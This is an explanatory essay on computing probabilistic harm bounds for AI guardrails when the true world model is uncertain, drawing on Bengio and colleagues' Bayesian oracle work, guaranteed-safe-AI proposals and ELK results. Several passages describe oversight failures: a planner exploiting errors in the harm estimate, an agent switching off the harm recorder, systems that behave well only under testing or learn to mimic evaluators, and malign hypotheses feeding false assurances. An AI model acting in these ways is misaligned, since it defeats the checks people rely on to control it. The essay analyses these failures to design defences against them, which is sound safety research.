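# Probabilistic safety bounds when the right world model is uncertain

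## What it means to bound harm without knowing the right world model

A probabilistic safety bound is an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. This limit is hard to compute for an AI system that acts in the open world, because the probability of harm depends on how the world works and nobody has a correct model of the world. A line of research that began in 2020 tries to compute the limit without one. The method keeps many candidate models, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence, and refuses an action if a model that still fits reasonably well assigns that action a high probability of harm.

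### A drug dose as an example

Suppose a program, the *planner*, searches for doses of a new cancer drug and proposes one for the next patient. A *world model* is a hypothesis about how the drug behaves in people, exact enough to assign probabilities to observations, such as liver enzyme levels after a week, and to the consequences of a dose. The *harm variable* is whether the patient has a severe toxic reaction, and every world model assigns that event a probability at every dose. The *true model* is the world model that generates what happens to patients, and its identity is unknown. A *guardrail* is a check that runs before each dose and allows or rejects it based on an estimate of harm.

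Oncologists already use a check of roughly this kind. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* (Yan, Cruz-Correa and colleagues, 2026) reports a first-in-human trial in 30 patients with advanced breast, ovarian or endometrial cancer. The investigators modelled toxicity with a two-parameter curve, so each setting of the parameters amounts to one world model. After each group of patients, they recomputed the weight on each setting, and they gave a dose to new patients only if the risk that it was an overdose was below 25 percent. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) describes the general design, in which investigators choose the next dose so that its probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, given all the data so far, equals a limit set beforehand.

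A model's *prior* is its weight before we observe the data, and its *posterior* is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posteriors by multiplying each model's prior by the probability of the data under that model, then rescaling so that the weights sum to one. As an example with three models and invented numbers, suppose six patients have taken a low dose, none had a severe reaction, and the planner now proposes a much higher dose.

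| World model | Prior | Harm at the low dose | Posterior after six patients | Harm at the proposed dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: toxicity hardly depends on dose | 60% | 5% | 74% | 5% |
| Steady: toxicity climbs with dose | 30% | 20% | 13% | 30% |
| Cliff: toxicity jumps above some dose | 10% | 5% | 12% | 70% |

The results from the six patients cut the steady model's weight by more than half. The flat and cliff models make identical predictions at the low dose, so the odds between them stay at six to one however many low-dose patients the trial enrols. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the same point about causal models in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post of February 2024, where he writes that even infinite observational data can fit several of them. A learning method that uses only one well-fitting model will sometimes make wrong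 predictions with high confidence.

The guardrail needs a rule for combining the models' probabilities of harm. The *posterior average harm*, which weights each model's figure by its posterior, is 16 percent. The *worst credible harm* is the highest figure from any model in the *credible set*, the models with enough posterior weight to be taken seriously. If a weight of 12 percent is enough, the set includes the cliff model and the worst credible harm is 70 percent. With a rejection threshold of 20 percent, the guardrail would admit the dose if it used the average and reject it if it used the worst credible harm. The overdose rule from the cancer trial instead adds up the posterior weight of the models under which the dose is too high. If "too high" means a harm probability above one third, only the cliff model meets that condition. Its 12 percent weight is under the rule's 25 percent limit,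 so the patient gets the drug.

When the guardrail rejects a proposal, the system defers to what this literature calls a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy that picks the action instead. In the cancer trial, the investigators always made the final decision, considering the model's recommendation alongside laboratory results and other safety data.

All of these calculations also require *realizability*, the assumption that the true model is on the list with a prior weight above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data are. A 1993 drug trial illustrates the danger of a missing model. The antiviral fialuridine destroyed patients' livers; five people died and two needed transplants. The review *Beyond Body Weight* traces the damage to a mitochondrial transporter that only humans have, and notes that studies in several animal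 species had found no sign of it. A list of candidate models based on the animal results would probably have left out the true one, and caution about the models on that list would not have helped.

### The committee

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a committee of wise people to illustrate the choice between the average and the worst case. The members hold different theories of the world that fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member states the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Averaging their answers amounts to a vote with equal weights, which comes out right if the majority agrees with the correct member, but if that member is in the minority, the others outvote them.

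Nine members of the committee put the probability of harm at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 80 percent, so the average is 8.9 percent. If the tenth member is correct, the true probability is about nine times that average. The highest estimate is a safe upper bound because the true probability is at most 80 percent whichever member is correct, and the committee doesn't need to find out who that is.

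Candidate theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability. This makes the method usable, because with enough candidates there will always be some absurd theory under which a given action is catastrophic. But it also means the bound is no longer certain to hold, since there is some chance that a theory dismissed as implausible is the right one. Most of the mathematics in this field goes into keeping that chance small.

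There is still a decent case for using the average. If each of the ten members is equally likely to be correct, 8.9 percent is the right probability for anyone who knows only that much, and a person who acts on such figures across many committees will see harm at about the predicted rate. A decision theorist could assign losses to harm and to refusing, then minimise the expected loss without singling out the worried member. But the average can't provide an upper limit that holds in the one world that is real. The worst credible figure can, but when the committee blocks an action because of it, nine times in ten the worried member is wrong and the action carried a 1 percent risk. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They point out that some simple theories might fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

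### Guaranteed safe AI

The committee's rule belongs to a larger programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should have to back their safety claims with quantitative guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Such a guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model, which may be a single model or a distribution over models, describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee by checking the system against the specification, relative to the world model.

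In the dosing example, the weighted toxicity models are the world model, the specification is that the chance of a severe reaction must be at most 20 percent, and the verifier compares the estimated harm with that threshold. Bengio and colleagues use the same division. They contribute mainly to the verifier, with an upper bound on harm under the true model that is computed from quantities a learning system could in principle estimate.

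Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of quite different strengths and rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a procedure that would cover every case if it ran forever is level 6. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including the special case of a proof that this probability is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. They count guarantees as strong from level 8. The Bayesian guardrail is hard to place on this scale. With exact posteriors it comes close to level 9. With a neural network approximating the posterior, it probably drops towards level 6, where more computation improves the assurance but nobody knows how much has been achieved.

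A probabilistic bound is weaker than a formal proof of safety in two ways. It tolerates some harm, up to the rejection threshold, and it can be wrong with a probability that the designer sets, called the *failure allowance* (δ). A smaller allowance generally gives a looser bound.

A safety proof holds only relative to its world model, so the gap between a proof and a probabilistic bound is narrower than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over a thousand steps is only about 37 percent. With either approach, whether the world model is right is a matter of probability, but the Bayesian method at least includes that uncertainty in the calculation. Even so, Bengio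 writes in his February post that it would be "even better" for a neural network to prove that no plausible hypothesis gives the action a harm probability above the threshold, an approach he credits to Dalrymple.

One reason to check each action when the planner proposes it, instead of certifying the planner once, is that evaluations before release are only spot checks, as Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a second blog post from 2024. They can reveal a problem, but a system that passes them may still be dangerous, since conditions in use differ from conditions in testing and a system may recognise a test and behave well for its duration. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release and whose safety precautions users got around within a day. No one can test every possible input, but checking whether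 one particular action is safe in one particular situation is a much smaller problem. A run-time check also uses the latest evidence, so a dose that the guardrail rejects today may pass after data from the next group of patients arrive. However, the system cannot act until the whole computation finishes.

### Where the idea comes from

This line of work began with *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which defined an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world models and sometimes lets a mentor choose instead. In a February 2024 post, Bengio applied the worst-case idea to a filter that rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts it will cause major harm. Later that year, he, Cohen and five co-authors developed this into theorems and a small simulation in the *Bayesian Oracle* paper, which was published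 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Earlier in 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, a broader design for a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals, and in June Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to work on AI that is safe by design. Most recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trained predictor that approximates the posterior and serves as a guardrail. Its guarantee is relative to the posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the posterior misses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

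### Planners that leave the data

In a clinical trial, each new dose stays fairly close to the last one. Yan and colleagues capped every increase at threefold, and their protocol allowed a tighter cap of twofold after a dose-limiting toxicity. A general planner has no such cap unless somebody builds one in. It searches for the highest-scoring action, which may lie far from anything in the data, where the flat model and the cliff model make different predictions.

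It isn't always obvious that an action falls outside what the data cover. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received the antibody TGN1412 at 1/500 of the dose that had caused no adverse effects in monkeys, and all six had a life-threatening immune reaction. The dose was tiny, but the evidence for its safety came from another species. *TGN1412*, a review of the disaster, adds that the monkeys had shown a low-level release of the same immune signals, which should have prompted more caution. A model that predicted more danger therefore had some support, but the people who calculated the starting dose gave it too little weight.

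Those investigators were not trying to get a dangerous dose past a check. A planner searching for actions that the guardrail admits may, without intending to, end up at exactly the actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues end their paper with the worry that a planner might learn where the harm estimate is wrong and exploit the errors, and they leave open how to rule that out. The bound covers any action, including unfamiliar ones, if the true model is in the credible set and the posterior is exact, but we can't be sure of either in a deployed system. When a planner proposes actions unlike anything in the data, does the worst credible harm still exceed the true probability of harm, and does the guardrail still admit any useful actions?

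## Defining harm and choosing the candidate world models

Before computing any bound, the builder of a guardrail has to decide what counts as harm and which world models are candidates. The bound covers only the chosen harm variable, and a danger that none of the candidates predicts will not raise the worst credible harm.

### Ways to define harm

In the 2024 oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues allow any yes-or-no event to be defined as harm. They leave open what makes something harmful, for example whether it must leave a person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

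The simplest option is a fixed rule over outcomes. A world model τ predicts the next state s′ after an action a in state s, and the rule gives the probability that s′ is harmful. The action's harm probability under τ is a sum over next states:

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ_s′ P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

(The paper also sums over the reward that comes with each next state, which changes nothing if the rule ignores rewards.) With invented figures for the drug trial, the calculation for the proposed high dose looks like this:

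| Liver enzymes after a week | Rule: chance this is a severe reaction | Flat model | Cliff model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 79% | 10% |
| Raised | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Very high | 100% | 1% | 65% |
| **Harm probability** | | **5%** | **70%** |

Both models use the same rule, so they differ only in which enzyme levels they predict. If nobody observes harm directly, the trial data can correct those predictions but not the rule. If the rule wrongly treats raised enzymes as harmless, every candidate shares the mistake, so taking the worst credible harm doesn't help. Bengio and colleagues mention that a language model could write the rule, "perhaps unreliably".

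Alternatively, the data can include harm as an observed label. Each state then has a label for whether harm occurred, and an action's harm probability is the probability of reaching a state labelled harmful. Every labelled outcome also updates the posterior. But this approach needs examples, and there are none of the worst catastrophes. In his February 2024 post, Bengio argues against asking people to label examples of harm, because a learner could too easily overfit them.

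He would rather have people describe the harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would then consider every plausible interpretation of that description, given all the human culture in its data. Each candidate pairs a world model with one interpretation. If a protocol forbids "serious injury", one interpretation might include only permanent organ damage, while another might include any reaction that puts the patient in hospital. An action passes only if it is acceptable under every credible pair.

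Adding readings is appealing, but it spreads the posterior over more candidates. If the cliff model has a posterior probability of 12 percent and two readings split it equally, each model-reading pair has 6 percent. A credible set that admits only candidates above 10 percent would then exclude both pairs, although it would have included the cliff model before the split. A builder who adds readings therefore also needs to lower the threshold.

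In their 2026 paper on a trained predictor, Bengio and colleagues let the designers specify harm as a sentence that must be true or false. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" qualifies, but "Red is the best color" doesn't. They don't guarantee that the predictor converges to the moral truth, so "the patient dies within 30 days" is a much safer specification than "the treatment is unjust". They also measure harm against what would happen if the system abstained. For example, a very sick patient might have a 10 percent chance of liver failure without a drug and 12 percent with it. An absolute limit of 9 percent would rule out every option, including doing nothing, even though the drug multiplies the odds of liver failure by only about 1.2.

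The same paper concedes that choosing the right harmful event is very difficult, and that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". It adds that the definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the predictor's training. That may keep flaws in the definition from distorting the predictor, but I don't think it helps the guardrail much, because a planner searching for admissible actions puts the definition under this same optimisation pressure.

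### Why the list has to be countable

A set is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. The set of all computer programs is countable because each program is a finite string of symbols. The real numbers are uncountable, and so are the toxicity curves in the cancer trial if their two parameters can take any real value.

The guarantees hold only if the true model has positive prior weight, and only countably many models can have positive weight. Since the weights sum to one, fewer than ten models can have more than 10 percent each, fewer than a thousand can have more than 0.1 percent each, and so on for smaller thresholds, so we can number all the models with positive weight.

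For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues rely on Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem. It shows that the posterior concentrates on the true model as data accumulate, except for a set of possible true models whose total prior weight is zero. In a countable class, a model with positive weight can't belong to that set, but in an uncountable class every model may have zero weight, so the true one could be an exception. Other theorems cover many such cases, including smooth curves with a few parameters, where the posterior normally concentrates on the true values. A builder can also restrict the parameters to a fine grid, though the true values will then probably fall between grid points.

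### Weighting models by their length

Bengio suggests representing hypotheses as computer programs of any size and giving shorter ones more weight. With a *description-length prior*, a program that takes L bits to write has a weight proportional to 2^−L. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. To keep the sum of the weights finite, no complete program can also be the beginning of another. Without that restriction, all 2^L strings of L bits could be programs, and their weights would add up to one at every length, making the total infinite.

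Evidence can also be measured in bits. In the dosing example, six patients without a reaction were (0.95/0.80)⁶ ≈ 2.8 times as probable under the flat model as under the steady one, which is about 1.5 bits of evidence for the flat model. A longer program becomes more probable than a shorter one when the evidence in its favor exceeds the difference in their lengths, both measured in bits.

This prior favours regularities that hold everywhere, since a program encodes a general law once but has to list every exception. Bengio expects it to favour human theories too, because a program can refer to a known theory instead of spelling it out. A reference to one of 67 million documents takes only 26 bits. He therefore argues that if the AI has read the scientific literature and keeps every theory that fits the data, it can predict harm whenever a person could do so from a plausible human theory.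 Bad theories can be referred to just as briefly, so the data have to rule them out.

A description-length prior favours simpler models, even when a more complex one is more dangerous. The flat model needs one number, while the cliff model also needs the height of the jump and the dose at which it happens. Specifying that dose as one of 16 levels takes four bits, which alone gives the flat model sixteen times the prior weight of the cliff model. Data from low-dose patients can't reverse this, so the more dangerous cliff model stays at a disadvantage until someone collects data that can distinguish the two.

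### Broad and narrow classes

The 2026 predictor paper uses about the broadest class possible. Bengio and colleagues allow causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or code, and require each to have positive prior weight. They base their case for realizability on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The class should therefore be able to express every known scientific model. But exact inference over such a class is intractable, so the posterior is an ideal that a network is trained to approximate. The true model's prior weight may also be tiny, roughly 10⁻³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit program, which matters a great deal when setting the credibility level.

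The simulation in the oracle paper is at the other extreme. Bengio and colleagues give an agent ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The reward is the number of those features an action has, plus random noise, and harm occurs when it exceeds a threshold. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all with equal prior weight, and a computer can update each list's weight exactly after each reward. The true list is always among the candidates because the simulation draws it from the same 1,024. Nobody can arrange that outside a simulation, and a set of candidates that omits the true model needs separate treatment.

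### When the data show only recorded harm

A label is an entry in a record, and the entry can be wrong. The oracle paper compares two candidate models that differ only in what H means. In the *harm model*, H is 1 when harm has occurred, while in the *record model*, H is 1 when the recording process registers harm. As long as the recording process works, the two events coincide and both models assign the same probability to every observation.

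Bayes' rule gives the ratio of their posteriors, with the rescaling factor cancelling out:

P(harm model | data) / P(record model | data) = [P(harm model) / P(record model)] × Π_t [P(z_t | past, harm model) / P(z_t | past, record model)]

Every factor in the product equals one, so the ratio stays at the prior ratio no matter how many observations are made. Bengio and colleagues warn against expecting the harm model to come to dominate naturally, even if the recorder never makes a mistake.

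The problem is worse when recording fails. Suppose a dose causes severe reactions in 70 percent of patients, but the hospital has stopped reporting them. The harm model, which treats the reports as accurate, gives each clean report a probability of 30 percent. A record model that includes the reporting failure gives each one a probability of 100 percent. Six clean reports in a row therefore cut the ratio of the harm model's probability to the record model's by a factor of about 1,400. The evidence counts against the model we want because the observations come from the recording process.

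A cautious guardrail can work without identifying the right model, provided it keeps both. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of both models staying in the credible set for as long as the recorder works approaches one as the set's entry requirement, α, falls towards zero. Suppose the planner proposes switching the recorder off. The record model predicts no recorded harm. If the harm model counts tampering as harm, it assigns the action a harm probability near 100 percent, so the worst credible harm is high and the guardrail blocks the action. An average with 10 percent of the weight on the harm model and 90 percent on the record model would be only about 10 percent, and the action would pass a 20 percent threshold.

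This protection has to work the first time, because false records from a successful act of tampering could push the harm model out of the credible set. It also works only if the builder included tampering in the definition of harm. It doesn't protect against a recorder that breaks by itself, since there is no proposed action to refuse.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A similar ambiguity arises whenever a system learns about harm from people, because it might learn either what is harmful or what people would call harmful. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its trainers can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem in 2021, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states it formally.

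One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by an engineer. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of the code's correctness. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that learns to predict the verdict an evaluation simulator.

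Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second result doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out avoiding the problem with a method that does distinguish between them, perhaps by examining their internals. The researchers say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. They assume that the trainers and the system use the same variables to describe the world, so the practical problem could well be harder.

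This is a serious objection to the guardrail, which depends on honest estimates of harm. When one of the oracle paper's co-authors shared it on an AI safety forum in August 2024, they predicted that most readers would ask whether getting the Bayesian oracle was the hard part, and whether that required solving ELK. The co-author answered yes and said Bengio would probably agree.

Bengio's later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that safety requires only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which the system may withhold what it knows but won't lie. In this proposal, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, the training data records a contested claim only as something a particular source said, and whether the claim is true remains an unobserved variable. If a manufacturer writes that a dose is safe, the predictor has to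 consider "the dose is safe" as a possible explanation for the statement. The guardrail can then query the predictor on whether the dose is safe, instead of on what a manufacturer or a doctor would say.

The variable named "the dose is safe" may not end up meaning that the dose is safe. Bengio and colleagues argue that the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims from many sources, so a hidden meaning would take extra bits to describe and lose weight under the prior. This argument is plausible for facts with plenty of independent evidence, but less convincing where nearly all the evidence is human opinion, because "experts would call it safe" may fit that evidence just as compactly. They present the argument as a premise that needs empirical testing and acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is "not fully resolved", since a network might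 encode beliefs that no sentence expresses.

A guardrail with an exact posterior could keep "harmful" and "people would call it harmful" as separate candidates and use the higher of the two estimates. Friedl and colleagues' theorems concern training methods that produce a single system, which may have learned only one of these candidates.

### Misleading hypotheses in a simplicity prior

The *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior, covers all programs for an idealised computer and gives shorter ones more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out Christiano's argument that intelligent beings inside some of those programs could manipulate the prior's predictions.

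A short program can simulate a large universe with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in it. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with the universal prior. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce that person's data exactly, until a decision they want to influence comes up. Describing this hypothesis takes only the bits needed to specify the laws of their universe and where to read the output. That might be fewer bits than it takes to describe our own world and locate our sensors in it. A guardrail using this hypothesis would get perfect predictions for years, and then a false assurance about one crucial action.

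The program only has to specify laws under which intelligence evolves, and a description-length prior does not penalize the enormous running time. This addresses the objection that intelligence may not be algorithmically simple. The online discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* suggests that the manipulation may fail because it requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it, and there may be no such gap. A commenter replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency.

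Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms capable of a difficult, coordinated harm to occupy a small part of the space of models, since most mechanisms lack the necessary structure. But a description-length prior favors shorter programs, so one short program can outweigh a huge number of long ones. They also argue that if a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by querying the predictor's explanations, and the posterior would assign high probability to the harms that agent causes. This argument works for a hypothesis that describes the agent's harms accurately, but it is less reassuring for one whose predictions are the means of deception.

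The worst-credible-harm rule defends better against false assurances. Adding a hypothesis that predicts safety can't lower a maximum, so it can do damage only by taking so much weight that the true model drops out of the credible set. The oracle paper's guarantee limits that risk whatever else is on the list, provided the entry requirement is low enough relative to the true model's prior weight. False alarms are harder to prevent, because a single credible hypothesis that predicts disaster after every action stops the system from doing anything. None of the 1,024 candidates in the simulation can describe an inhabited universe, but a builder who chooses a class that narrow has much less reason to believe it contains the true model.

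## Computing the bound from the posterior

Once a designer has a harm variable and a countable list of world models, computing the bound requires only each model's posterior and the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data, which holds after enough observations. Their other bounds apply to data of any kind and hold from the start with a probability the designer sets.

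In the formulas, the models are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and i* is the number of the true model.

- π_0(i) is the prior of model i, and π_t(i) is its posterior after t observations.
- P_i(z) is the probability that model i assigns to an observation z. For measurements on a continuous scale, densities take the place of probabilities and integrals take the place of sums.
- h_t(i) is the probability of harm that model i assigns to the proposed action, given the situation and the data so far.

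Three invented models, A, B and C, will serve as the example throughout. They start with equal priors.

| Model | Prior π_0 | Posterior π_t | Harm h_t | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

Because the priors are equal, the relative sizes of the posteriors depend only on how well each model fits the data, which are 14 times as probable under A as under C. The posterior average harm is the sum of the last column, 0.042. A guardrail with a rejection threshold of 5 percent would therefore allow the action, even though it has a 60 percent chance of causing harm if C is the true model.

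### Independent data

Proposition 3.1 in the oracle paper covers independent observations from the same fixed distribution, as when a trial gives the same dose to a series of unrelated patients. If the true model has a positive prior and no two models are the same distribution, then with probability one the true model's posterior π_t(i*) tends to 1 and, after some time N, is the highest on the list.

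The log-odds between the true model and a rival j show why:

ln[π_t(i*) / π_t(j)] = ln[π_0(i*) / π_0(j)] + Σ_s ln[P_i*(z_s) / P_j(z_s)]

Each observation z_s adds one term to the sum. The average size of a term, when the data come from the true model, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two models:

D(i* ‖ j) = Σ_z P_i*(z) × ln[P_i*(z) / P_j(z)]

This is positive unless the two distributions are identical. When they differ, the law of large numbers implies that the log-odds grow without limit, so the rival model's posterior probability shrinks towards zero.

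That argument handles one rival at a time, so with infinitely many rivals, some other model might still be ahead at every moment. Doob's theorem rules this out for a countable list of models by covering all the rivals at once; *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. Once the true model's posterior stays above one half, the others together have less than one half, so none can overtake it and N exists.

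The bound follows from this with very little algebra. Find the model m with the largest product π_t(m) × h_t(m), and use that model's harm probability h_t(m) as the estimate. Proposition 3.3 states that from time N onwards this estimate is at least the true probability of harm, h_t(i*). The proof is one line:

π_t(i*) × h_t(m) ≥ π_t(m) × h_t(m) ≥ π_t(i*) × h_t(i*)

The left inequality holds because the true model has the highest posterior after N. The right one holds because m has the largest product. Dividing both ends by π_t(i*) gives h_t(m) ≥ h_t(i*).

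In the example, C has the largest product, 0.030, so the estimate is C's harm probability, 0.60, and the guardrail rejects the action. C's harm probability is 60 times A's, so the guardrail will keep using it until A's posterior is more than 60 times C's. A's posterior is currently only 14 times C's.

The estimate can stay far too high for very safe actions even late in the process. Suppose the true model has a posterior of 0.99 and gives an action a 0.1 percent chance of harm, while a rival with a posterior of 0.005 predicts certain harm. Multiplying each model's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.00099 for the true model and 0.005 for the rival. The rival's product is larger, so the estimate is the rival's harm probability, 100 percent.

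### Nobody knows when N has passed

Proposition 3.3 is hard to use in practice because nobody can tell whether they have reached N. N depends on which model is true, how closely the competing models resemble it, and random variation in the data.

Suppose C is true and the next patients take a blood test that comes back positive for 10 percent of patients under A and 50 percent under C. The log-odds move towards C by an average of 0.51 per patient. C trails A by ln 14 ≈ 2.64, so it needs about five more patients to catch up. If C instead predicts 12 percent positives, the average gain is only 0.0021 and catching up takes about 1,250 patients. These are averages, and N comes later, since it is the time after which C never loses the lead. The paper gives no general rate, but notes that the central limit theorem would supply one if the variances of the log-odds steps were finite and bounded across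 all the models.

Before N, the estimate may be badly wrong. If C is true, the more informative test has a one in eight chance of giving three negative results in a row. Those results would raise the ratio of A's posterior to C's from 14 to about 82. A would then have the largest product, and the estimate would drop to 1 percent while the true figure was 60 percent. An observer who doesn't know which model is true can't distinguish this from a case where A is true and the low estimate is right.

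### Why the models must be distinct

The requirement that no two models be the same distribution is easy to overlook, and it excludes some cases that matter for safety. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) includes it in a statement of Doob's theorem under its usual name, *identifiability*, which means that different models must imply different distributions of the observations. Two models can make different predictions about harm and still imply the same distribution of the observations, as the harm and record models do while the recorder works, and the flat and cliff models do while every patient gets the low dose.

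The product rule can be permanently wrong when two models make identical predictions about the data, because no observation changes the odds between them. For example, two such models might have weights of 6/7 and 1/7 and harm probabilities of 5 and 20 percent. The products of weight and harm probability are about 0.043 and 0.029, so the rule selects the first model and its estimate is 5 percent. If the second model is the true one, that estimate is a quarter of the true value.

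A builder who recognised the pair could merge them into one model with their combined weight and the higher of their two harm probabilities, and Proposition 3.3 would apply again. But finding all such pairs in a list of arbitrary programs is infeasible.

### When the data depend on earlier actions

Independence is also unrealistic for a system that acts. Investigators in a dosing trial choose each dose after looking at earlier results, and a planner changes its behaviour as it learns. In the general case, a model therefore assigns a probability to the next observation given everything before it, P_i(z | past). The list of models may contain duplicates, because the results that follow hold even if the models aren't distinct.

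Without independence, the true model's posterior need not tend to 1. But it rarely falls far below the model's prior, and this weaker fact is enough for the bound.

To prove this, Bengio and colleagues look at the inverse of that posterior, W_t = 1/π_t(i*). It is large when the true model looks implausible. Write M_t(z) for the probability of the next observation averaged over all models:

M_t(z) = Σ_j π_t(j) × P_j(z | past)

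Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's posterior by P_i*(z | past) and divides it by M_t(z). Its inverse changes the other way:

W_{t+1} = W_t × M_t(z) / P_i*(z | past)

Now take the average of W_{t+1} over the next observation, which comes from the true model. Each possible z contributes with weight P_i*(z | past), and this cancels the denominator:

E[W_{t+1} | past] = Σ_z P_i*(z | past) × W_t × M_t(z) / P_i*(z | past) = W_t × Σ_z M_t(z) ≤ W_t

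The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true model. The M_t(z) add up to one over all observations, so they add up to at most one over these. So the expected next value of W_t never exceeds its present value, which makes W_t a *supermartingale* (Lemma 4.1).

To check this numerically with the blood test, suppose C is true, so W_t = 1/0.05 = 20, and B predicts 20 percent positives. The averaged probability of a positive is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.145.

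| Next result | Probability under C | Posterior of C afterwards | W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.172 | 5.8 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.029 | 34.2 |

The average of 5.8 and 34.2 is exactly 20. A single result can easily count against the true model, as the negative one does here, but W does not rise on average as results accumulate.

### Ville's inequality

The next step limits how high W_t can ever climb. For this the paper uses an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale never goes below zero and starts at W_0, then for any level λ > 0:

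P(W_t ≥ λ at some time t) ≤ W_0 / λ

The better-known Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one time fixed in advance. As *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) points out, Ville's inequality extends this limit to all time steps at once. If a guardrail applied Markov's inequality separately at each of 1,000 steps, the failure probabilities would add up to a total 1,000 times as large. Ville's inequality covers those steps and every later one without increasing the probability of failure.

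*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the full proof, which is short. We follow the process until it first reaches λ or until a deadline T, whichever comes first. Since the process doesn't rise on average, its expected value when we stop is at most W_0. In the histories where it reached λ, its value when we stop is at least λ, and in the rest it is at least zero. So λ times the probability of reaching λ by time T is at most W_0. This holds for every deadline, so it also holds with no deadline.

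Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality by treating W_t as the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Suppose an investor buys at W_0 and sells if the price ever reaches ten times that. If the chance of this were above 10 percent, the investor would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville's own work was about betting, and he proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some strategy of betting against the process makes the gambler infinitely rich if the event happens.

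Applying the inequality to the posterior only takes substitution. The process starts at W_0 = 1/π_0(i*). Set λ = 1/(δ × π_0(i*)), where δ is the failure allowance. The right-hand side becomes δ, and since a high W_t is a low posterior, the result is Proposition 4.2:

With probability at least 1 − δ, π_t(i*) ≥ δ × π_0(i*) at every time t.

In the example, each of the three models has a prior of 1/3. With δ = 0.1, the true model's posterior never falls below 0.033 with probability at least 90 percent, whichever model is true.

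### What the 90 percent refers to

This probability applies to the whole run as seen from the start, with data drawn from the true model. The probability at a later moment in the run can be very different.

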